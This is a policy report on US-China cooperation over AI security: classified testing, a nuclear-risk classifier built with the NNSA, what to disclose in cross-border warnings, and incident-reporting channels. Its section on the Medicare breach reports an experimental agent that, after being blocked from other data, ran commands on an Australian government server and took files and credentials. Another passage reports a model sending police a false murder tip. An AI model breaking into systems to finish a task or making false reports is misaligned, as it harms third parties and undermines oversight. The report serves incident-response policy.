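A security clearance is a government's decision to trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. The three American levels depend on the harm a leak could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Applicants answer a long questionnaire about their relatives, debts, drug use and foreign contacts, and investigators check the answers. The process can take more than half a year for Top Secret. With rare exceptions, only American citizens can hold a clearance, which excludes many researchers at American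 AI companies.

To read a classified file, a person needs both a clearance at its level and a work reason to see it. The most sensitive intelligence is also divided into compartments, each open only to people approved for that subject, so an evaluator with a Top Secret clearance may never learn how the NSA got into a particular foreign network. People read such material in rooms with soundproofed walls, alarmed doors and computers not connected to the internet, and they leave their phones outside. AI evaluators also can't start until someone installs the model and enough computing power on the secure network.

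Differences in clearance can also divide a delegation. During the SALT talks, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to describe Soviet weapons in such detail, because the civilians on his side were not cleared to know about them.

### Restricted Data

Nuclear secrets are covered by a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. It defines Restricted Data as information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out independently, whereas ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

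That rule is hard to enforce. In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government obtained a court order against publication, then dropped the case six months later after a newspaper printed similar information.

Read literally, the Atomic Energy Act treats a real nuclear weapons secret as Restricted Data even if a language model derived it from public sources. The developer can't easily find out whether its model has done this, because only someone who knows the secret can confirm the answer, and confirming it would reveal the secret. A company therefore needs the government's help to test a model properly for nuclear risk. No equivalent law covers biology or hacking, so a company that tests its own model for those dangers can generally publish what it finds.

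The act also restricts what the government can share with other countries. It can share weapons designs only under special agreements with allies, and it shares the most with Britain, under a 1958 agreement. It has no such agreement with China, so American negotiators could not explain to Beijing why a particular AI model's answer about nuclear weapons was dangerous.

### Testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risk

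The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic have worked together even though neither is allowed to show the other everything. Their Top Secret tests began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet and later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the company did not disclose the findings because the work was sensitive.

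After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic staff to read it. They used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

The two sides then had to check that the classifier worked. The NNSA could not reveal its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic invented test prompts based on examples from the NNSA. There were more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

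In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the 300 prompts were concerning, which leaves a small sample of about 80 benign ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of benign conversations would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of the 80. Among real users, few of whom are trying to build a bomb, that error rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones.

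The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of its real traffic. It flagged conversations about Middle East news, which a second tool cleared after looking at several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who had not known it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that a model's abilities depend on its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never saw nuclear secrets. Her argument is strongest for facts that exist only in classified files and weaker for public facts that become dangerous when combined, because a capable model might combine them. The NNSA's findings would help settle the question, but they are secret.

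The arrangement also depends on politics. After President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic's lawsuits over the government's measures have had mixed results (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). In June, Asia Society still described the nuclear testing as ongoing.

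Two governments could copy the method without sharing any weapons secrets. Each could invent a few hundred prompts, label them as dangerous or harmless and ask the other side to label the same set. Where the labels differed, their experts would know they disagreed about a risk, even if neither side could explain its reasons. They would still have to choose the prompts carefully, because a list of everything the US government considers dangerous would help a country trying to build a bomb.

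### The classified cyber benchmark

The June 2026 executive order applies a similar division of knowledge to hacking, but less of the result is disclosed. Under Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the NSA director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, then decides whether a model crosses the secret threshold.

When a developer lends the government a covered model, the terms protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against theft by insiders. The government would keep such models in high-security environments and log everyone who uses them, according to Axios.

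Much of the surrounding framework is hidden too, although it isn't classified. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios reported in September that companies saw the final text at an August meeting but could not scan or photograph it, so they were largely relying on memory. People in the industry told Semafor that firms outside the meeting may decline to take part because they know too little about the framework.

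The reason for classifying the benchmark is sound. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a public version could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. She adds that even a model's own developers may not learn the threshold if they lack clearances.

Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy differently, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, for both attack and defence. Chinese officials could quote this as proof that American safety testing also serves American hacking. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, which is unlikely to have reassured those officials.

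### When the other side can't see the threshold

A government can't ask another country to respect a limit that it refuses to describe. If Washington told Beijing only that each should warn the other about "covered" models, Chinese officials would not know which of their own models to report or whether Washington had kept the agreement. American allies have the same problem. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether the framework allows the government to share models with foreign governments.

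A secret threshold also becomes less secret each time someone applies it. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that a model scoring 60% on a public hacking test is covered and one scoring 30% isn't. Chinese testers can infer that the threshold lies between those scores, though only roughly, because the public test measures something slightly different from the secret one. If they then learn that a model scoring 45% is covered, they have halved the range, and a few more announcements would narrow it further.

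The two governments could avoid this by agreeing on a separate public threshold for diplomatic purposes, while the NSA keeps its own secret threshold for decisions at home. Beijing would hear about every model above the public threshold without learning where the secret one is. The public threshold should be low enough to catch models early, even if this means some unnecessary warnings.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long published export control thresholds for encryption and computing hardware while keeping its assessment methods classified. Similarly, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1974, set a public limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests, while both countries kept their warhead designs secret. The two governments then argued for years over whether Soviet tests had exceeded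 the limit, because outsiders could only roughly estimate the size of an explosion.

An AI line would cause similar arguments unless the governments also agreed on a way to measure it. It would also need frequent revision. UK AISI has replaced its simulated network "The Last Ones" with harder ones, and GPT-6 Astra broke into the hardest of them in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

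Sandia National Laboratories has spent decades working out how to let an inspector check a secret object without seeing it. Its engineers built a device that measures the radiation from a nuclear warhead, compares it with a stored pattern and shows only whether the two match. Evaluators could similarly build a sealed computer that runs an agreed test on an AI model and reports only a pass or a fail. The difficulty in both cases is that each side has to believe that the other hasn't tampered with the machine. Sandia's experience with this problem is the best argument for giving it the role that Camp and Bachman propose in unofficial talks with Chinese experts.

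### Telling Beijing that a model has crossed the line

Suppose American evaluators find that an unreleased model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus, which crosses a public threshold that the US and Chinese governments have both accepted. The US government wants to warn China. The table divides up the information it has in this case, and in a second case where the model instead breaks into the control systems of power stations. The approval column is a proposal, since no published rule covers such a warning.

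| Fact | Treatment | Reason | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model crossed the agreed line | Share | This is the warning | Political head of the dialogue |
| Its name, release date and whether anyone can download it | Share | The other side needs these to prepare | Commerce Department, after hearing the company |
| How evaluators tested it | Summarize: number of attempts, time allowed, safeguards on or off | Makes the warning credible | Agency that ran the test |
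| Its score | Summarize: "just over" or "far over" the line | An exact score on a secret test helps locate the secret threshold | Agency that ran the test |
| The company's safeguards | Summarize | Details may be trade secrets or help people evade them | Company and Commerce Department |
| Biological case: the virus and the model's instructions | Keep secret | They would help someone make it | Health Department, which should refuse |
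| Cyber case: the flaws and the attack code | Keep secret until repaired | They would help attackers | NSA and CISA |
| The NSA's threshold | Keep secret | Reveals what American agencies can detect | NSA director |
| Intelligence on who might misuse the model | Keep secret, unless lives depend on it | Could expose a source | Director of National Intelligence |

American intelligence agencies have a standard format for such a message, with the full report at the top of the page and a version for wider release below a "tear line", so that an official can pass on the lower part by itself. The lower part of the biological report might read: "An American model has exceeded the agreed biological threshold by a wide margin. Experts tested it with its safeguards off. The company has postponed the release and does not plan to publish the weights."

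Each agency that supplied a fact checks that those sentences don't reveal anything it wants to protect. The company then gets a few hours to object to disclosing trade secrets, which federal officials generally may not reveal without legal authority. The backstopping office settles disagreements, and Bessent or his deputy approves the final text. To save time, the agencies should fill in a table like this one before any model crosses a line. They already write guides on which facts to classify and at what level, and a guide on which facts to release would work the same way.

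In the cyber case, the model might find a flaw in equipment that both American and Chinese power stations use. Keeping the flaw secret would leave the Chinese stations exposed, but describing it to the Chinese government might help Chinese hackers attack the American ones. The US government could instead report it to the manufacturer, which would repair it for customers in both countries. The June order set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate such repairs, and the government already has a committee that decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying.

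The government has just published something close to a tear-line message. On 2 December the national cyber director's office, the NSA and CISA announced that AI developers had made discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. They let banks know to speed up their upgrades without showing criminals where to attack.

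A summary is easy to disbelieve, though. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. President Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. The United States could not prove its case without exposing its sources. A warning about an AI system can be a little more convincing, because evaluators can describe how they ran the test even if they withhold the answers.

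### Which safety knowledge to share

Negotiators will also want to discuss how to make models safer, and much of that knowledge isn't classified. RAND warns that safety techniques can also improve a rival's models. For example, developers train models to behave by using people's ratings of the models' answers, and the same technique could teach a model Communist Party ideology. Research into what happens inside a model has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that are short of advanced chips.

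Sharing a technique could backfire even if it only improved safety. During the Cold War, the United States shared the technology of permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. It withheld the technology from Pakistan, partly because officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it were more confident of its control over them. RAND worries that China might likewise respond to shared safety techniques by putting slightly safer but still unreliable AI into its military.

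RAND considers the objection that Chinese researchers would soon discover most of these techniques for themselves, but replies that a lead of a few months could still matter. CAISI's more recent estimates put Chinese models only about four to eight months behind, so giving away a few months would give away much of the lead. But the estimates also suggest that secrecy won't protect a technique for long. Before approving a technical exchange, an official should ask how much capability it would pass on and how soon the other side would gain that capability anyway.

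The less technical subjects that RAND would start with offer enough common ground to fill an agenda. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk they tracked except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since revoked one of the most important American ones.

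The permissive action links also show why such meetings are worth holding even when they produce little. RAND argues that sharing the locks with Moscow was possible because American and Soviet experts already had a record of dealing with each other. The lack of such a record made cooperation with China and Pakistan harder.

### A cleared agency or an open body with a cleared unit

A government can set up an agency where all staff hold clearances, or an open technical body in which a small unit handles classified information. For the 45-person body in the staffing estimate, that unit might have a dozen people: four evaluators, a lawyer, a manager, and the six specialists in weapons, biology and security.

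An advantage of the fully cleared agency is that colleagues can talk freely. An evaluator who sees a strange result can ask a weapons expert what it means. In the open body, the expert may have to say she can't discuss it, and uncleared staff may keep improving a test she knows is useless.

An open body can recruit more easily than one whose staff need clearances. If a Top Secret clearance takes eight months, an evaluator on a four-year term spends a sixth of that term waiting, whereas an open body can start new staff on unclassified tests at once. It can also hire foreigners. An American leads one of UK AISI's teams, but a fully cleared American agency could rarely hire a Briton. Cleared staff must also report continuing contacts with foreigners, and many must submit their writing for government review before publication. Scientists who like to publish and who know Chinese researchers personally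 may find these rules hard to accept.

The need for scientific scrutiny is another reason to prefer the open body. Two reports gave GLM-5.2 different scores on the same benchmark, and outsiders can see this only because both reports are public. Under the June order, the NSA director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They have secure facilities and don't depend on the developers for money. They would be a useful check on a cleared unit, but a Chinese delegation would still see only the verdict.

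Foreign trust is harder to win. Beijing will assume that any American body passes what it learns to the NSA, and Washington will assume that Chinese bodies report to Chinese intelligence, since Chinese law obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services. An open body can at least publish its methods and let foreign scientists try them. Its public record also gives it a reputation to lose if it lies. For domestic reasons, Representative Lori Trahan similarly argues that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026).

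The cleared agency is more vulnerable to espionage than it looks. Its staff have passed background checks, but all of them work near secrets, and Edward Snowden held a clearance when he copied NSA files in 2013. If only one unit is cleared, a spy has a dozen potential recruits instead of 45. However, the open body would still hold unreleased models, which a foreign service might want more than any test result. It would need locked rooms, access logs and checks on insiders for those models, even where the work is unclassified.

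Security clearances don't guarantee an agency access to AI models. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The open body with a cleared unit is the better choice for negotiations, and Britain already has something similar. UK AISI builds its simulated networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and publishes the results. The body's director should hold a clearance, so that the unit's warnings reach someone who can act on them. A member of the unit should also read every technical statement before the delegation makes it, and have the power to stop false ones. Otherwise, an uncleared evaluator could assure Beijing that no American model can attack a power grid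 when the unit knows of one that can.

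## Running a channel for reporting AI incidents between governments

A warning that every agency has approved still needs an office to receive it. A counterpart body's first daily job would be to run the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026. Neither government's announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), defines an incident. Five days before the White House announcement, Bessent told reporters that the United States wanted notice of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how this would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

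Citing the South China Morning Post, 최 reports in *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의* that US and Chinese officials were working in October on a basic AI cooperation framework for the Shenzhen summit and planned to settle the operating details later. The article adds that they were considering a standing body with researchers and company representatives. Neither government has published a framework.

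### Seven steps from a company to a foreign capital

A warning starts when someone notices what a model has done, and it is only useful once officials in another country understand it.

| Step | Who acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the incident | The company, or the owner of the affected system | The company doesn't check its agents' logs, and the victim's security tools miss the intrusion |
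| Report it at home | The company | It waits until it is sure of the facts, or writes to the wrong office |
| Verify it | Evaluators and cyber specialists | They can't see the model or its logs, so they repeat the company's mistakes |
| Compare it with the notification threshold | A duty officer with a technical adviser | The threshold is vague, and the officer plays safe by doing nothing |
| Clear a message | The backstopping office | One agency objects, and nobody can overrule it that night |
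| Send it | The duty officer | Nobody answers at the other end |
| Answer questions | Evaluators and the company | The people who know are asleep, or their lawyers have told them to keep quiet |

PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some of the organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic models targeted in the summer of 2026 never noticed. In their September accord with the White House, six companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

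Officials have to choose between speed and accuracy when they warn another government about an incident. If they send only what they have confirmed, the warning will be late, and if they forward a company's first email, it may contain errors. They could instead send two messages. The first would be a short form that the duty officer can send on her own authority. It would state when the incident began, whether it has stopped, which systems it affected, what remains unknown and when the next update will come. The second would go through full clearance and could take days.

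### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

On 15 September 1987, the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed an agreement to create a channel for routine warnings. Each country opened its own Nuclear Risk Reduction Center the following spring, the Americans in the State Department and the Soviets in the Defence Ministry. This was more modest than the crisis centre that Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted, where Americans and Soviets would work side by side. The agreement let each side decide on its own staffing but required their representatives to meet at least once a year. In Washington, watch officers cover the desk at all hours.

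The centres exchange written messages, most of them in fixed formats. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a strategic missile launch, with the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. Under the New START treaty alone, the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. This routine traffic keeps the staff in practice and lets them notice a broken link before an emergency.

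The centres have kept working even when relations were very bad. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would still announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. The Kremlin said an automatic warning had gone to Washington 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving brief notice through the nuclear channel.

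The record on hacking is less encouraging. In 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed to use the link that carries missile notices for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, and reportedly got a noncommittal reply. A better format would not have helped, because the message accused Russia of something it denied, whereas a missile notice gives the receiver information that both sides want it to have.

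The State Department's centre could handle AI notices too, which would spare a counterpart body most of the cost of its own duty desk.

### The convention that followed Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it came into force a month later.

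When an accident may affect other countries, the convention requires the government to tell them "forthwith" what happened, when and exactly where, either directly or through the IAEA. The government must then send further facts as they emerge and answer requests for more. The convention asks for the "assumed or established" cause, so a government can give its best guess. Each member also names a contact point, which must be available continuously. An AI agreement could copy all these rules.

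The reporting threshold is harder to copy. Governments must report a release of radioactive material that crosses or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, but the convention does not define significance. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected harmless traces of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance found in spent nuclear fuel. No government reported a release, and Russia denied having had an accident. Scientists later concluded that the most likely source was the Mayak reprocessing plant in the Urals. Under such a vague threshold, a government that wants to stay silent can argue that a release was too small to count.

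Europe learned of the ruthenium anyway because the wind carried it to other countries' instruments. An AI agent that breaks into a server leaves traces only in the victim's logs and the company's. A country receiving AI incident reports would therefore depend much more on the sender's honesty.

### Does Beijing answer?

Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a direct phone line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. American officials have still had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts during crises. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan island, and Chinese officials did not return the American embassy's calls for hours. On 4 February 2023, shortly after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart.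 Beijing refused, and later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

Other contacts with China have worked. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. In September 2024 China gave Washington advance notice of a long-range missile test in the Pacific. The two contacts that failed each came in the first hours after an incident, when Chinese officials probably had no instructions yet and refusing to talk was also a form of protest.

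An AI channel should therefore not depend on a conversation. A written notice is useful once someone reads it, even if no one replies. The two governments could also let duty officers acknowledge a message without asking their superiors, and agree that a sender who hears nothing within an hour will try the embassy. They have at least accepted that their military lines need improvement, since the September summit also produced an agreement to speed up talks on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

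### The Medicare breach, day by day

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then ran commands on the server of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia, where it also retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

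The agent got in on 18 June, American time. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from then to the company's email of 10 September. It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the Australian government released in November. The gap is therefore 83 days when both dates are given in the same time zone.

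The Australian government's systems did not detect the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had recorded it by 12 August. It told the government that it had spent the following weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

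OpenAI then emailed a public address for security tips, which attracts hoaxes and is checked once a day. On 15 September the agency confirmed the flaw and rated the incident's impact as "low". It told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. That afternoon a minister's aide asked whether anyone had contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute, and nobody had.

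| Stage | Time taken | Rule that would have helped | Time under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| From access to discovery | Up to 54 days | Companies check every day for agents that have got past a block on an outside system | A day or two, if the check works |
| From discovery to the email | At least 29 days | A first notice within 72 hours, with gaps allowed | 3 days |
| From the email to its first reader | 1½ days | A contact point that someone staffs at all hours | Minutes |
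| From the first reader to the ASD | 4 days | Forward the notice at once and verify it in parallel | The same day |
| From the ASD to the prime minister's office | 4 days | A standing list of people to tell | The same day |

The last four rules would have saved about five weeks. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. A law with a strict reporting deadline but no duty to monitor for incidents would give a company a reason not to check its logs.

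OpenAI's email also wrongly reported, after four weeks of checking, that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials. The company's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), set out the facts again, and IT-Online's account of it lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The missed error is a reason to send updates rather than wait longer before the first notice. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

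Private notice and publication can follow different timetables. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track". Delaying publication makes sense while the victim repairs the flaw, but the victim needs to know about the flaw at once.

### What should count as an incident

The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger for the US-China channel would be an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without authorization. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

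The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's, because it did no serious physical or economic harm. Albanese still complained to OpenAI's chief executive and announced the breach at the United Nations. Officials often can't tell in the first few days how serious a breach is, so a threshold based on harm would delay the warnings that are most useful early. A threshold based on access would produce too many notices if it covered every trivial website. Duty officers would stop reading them carefully, and neither government would want to send a rival a regular list of its companies' failures.

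The two governments could use both thresholds, with a different deadline for each. Entry into a government system or critical infrastructure would require notice within 72 hours, whatever the harm, and an incident that threatened lives or essential services would require immediate notice. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would add a third level. She told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders.

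Sisson also divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. These need different responses because a government wants to explain an accident it caused but hide an attack it ordered. However, the victim usually can't tell which has occurred, and a company may not know at first whether its own model misbehaved or an outsider misused it. Governments should therefore be able to send the first notice without classifying the incident. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union handled the same uncertainty by requiring immediate notice of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation.

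Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts that talks can go much further. He said the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because the United States is ahead in AI and China is close enough to think it can catch up. He still sees some value in dialogue for understanding the risks and building confidence. His argument is strongest against limits on development, which would affect who wins. It is weaker against incident reporting, because a notice that an agent has broken into a Chinese server gives Beijing information about its own server but little about how the model works. Even so, Triolo warns that the channel will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they send.

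### If the portal had been Chinese

Suppose the same agent had broken into a Chinese health ministry's statistics server on the same day. Security staff who noticed would have seen commands arriving from American computers and files leaving. They would have had good reason to suspect the NSA, since nothing would have led them to guess that a model was looking for spending on skin medicines. OpenAI would not have known for up to 54 days, so if Beijing had asked during that time, Washington could honestly have said only that it had no information.

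According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how the American and Chinese governments would assure each other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country.

Washington could send records of the incident: the question that OpenAI gave the model, the times of the model's commands and a list of the files it took. Chinese investigators could compare these with the server's own logs. To show that nobody had invented the records afterwards, each AI company could lodge a cryptographic hash of its agents' logs with an outside body every day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash from June would prove that the question about skin medicines existed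 then, but it would not rule out that an intelligence officer had asked the company to set it. The NSA's part in testing unreleased models under the June order makes that suspicion harder to dismiss.

Spies could also abuse the channel by passing off a deliberate intrusion as the work of a runaway agent. The excuse would become less believable after a few uses, particularly if the agents kept entering defence networks and never civilian ones. If the two centres kept a written record of every notice and reviewed it at a regular meeting, they would be able to see such a pattern.

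China might not want to reply, since a reply could confirm what was on the server or how long its staff took to notice. The rules should let it acknowledge a notice without confirming anything. An American company would also have reasons to keep quiet. The Australian task force was asked to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, and a company that told Beijing about a breach might expose its employees to arrest in China. The two governments could agree not to treat a notice as an admission of guilt, though neither would give up the right to investigate.

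### Whether American companies have to report

Triolo told VOA that before the channel could work, both countries would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. He said they would probably also need some technical staff assigned to the channel, either in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Two bills that would help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The September accord commits companies to find and fix safety problems, but not to tell a regulator about them or to meet a deadline.

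Some states have gone further. California gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition focuses on catastrophic risks and physical harm from stolen or uncontrolled models, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Reports under these laws go to state offices, which have no part in the talks with China.

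The Super Intelligence Force has demanded incident reports from companies, though no law yet backs the demand. On 10 October it told them to report runaway agents to the federal authorities immediately or face the consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and that the company took more than two months to tell the police. The task force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the published account described no penalties and no way to check compliance.

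A week later Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, said it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The October instruction therefore looks more like a threat than a rule. It may work on companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House, but a Chinese official could not rely on it. The task force's charter covers hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards as well as security breaches, according to Hindustan Times, so its February report could recommend a broad reporting duty, which Congress would still have to pass.

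Such a law would meet less resistance than one on licensing. Kwon told the Sydney inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and elsewhere. Companies will care more about what happens to them after they report. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system that NASA runs can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI law could similarly reduce penalties for companies that report within 72 hours and increase them for those that wait longer.

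The law would also have to cover incidents whose victims are abroad and models that a company uses only internally, like the agent that opened the Medicare files. It should state that the government may pass a company's report to a foreign government after removing trade secrets. Without that permission, the duty officer could have an accurate report but no legal authority to send it.

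## Finding the matching institution in China

A duty officer in Washington who has a company's report and permission to send it still has to know which office in Beijing will read it. A government therefore has to design its AI security body partly around the foreign institutions it will deal with. If the two bodies don't match in rank, function and technical expertise, one delegation will ask questions that the other can't answer.

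A dispute over rank can prevent two officials from talking. In 2021, American officials asked three times for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Beijing refused because it considered China's defence minister to be Austin's counterpart, even though the minister commands no troops. Austin finally spoke to the minister in April 2022.

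At the 2024 Geneva talks, the two delegations were mismatched in function. The Foreign Ministry's North America desk, which handles relations with the United States, led the Chinese team. According to Sheehan, the team also included the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), the state planning agency, the science and industry ministries and the Communist Party's foreign-affairs commission. The CAC is China's AI regulator, so its presence weakens Asia Society's claim that the channel failed because neither side sent institutions with authority over models.

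### What each Chinese body can decide

The Communist Party directs the Chinese state, partly through commissions of senior leaders. These commissions set the political direction and approve important decisions, while ministries and agencies write almost all the rules on AI. Some agencies also serve as a commission's office, so the same officials work for both the party and the state.

| Body | What it can decide | Who is above it | Topic Sheehan would give it |
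|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Which AI services may open to the public and what developers must test | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, chaired by Cai Qi | Compulsory testing |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic plans and computing infrastructure | Premier Li Qiang and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang | AI policy as a whole |
| Industry ministry (MIIT) | Industrial standards, and the AI rules it signs with the CAC | Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing | Applications and industry standards |
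| Science ministry | Research funding and advice to the leadership | Central Science and Technology Commission, chaired by Ding | Where the science is heading |
| Foreign Ministry | How to present China's position abroad | Central Foreign Affairs Commission | International governance |
| Commerce Ministry | Export controls and trade measures | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | None |
| Public security and state security ministries | Policing of networks, and intelligence | The party's security commissions | None |

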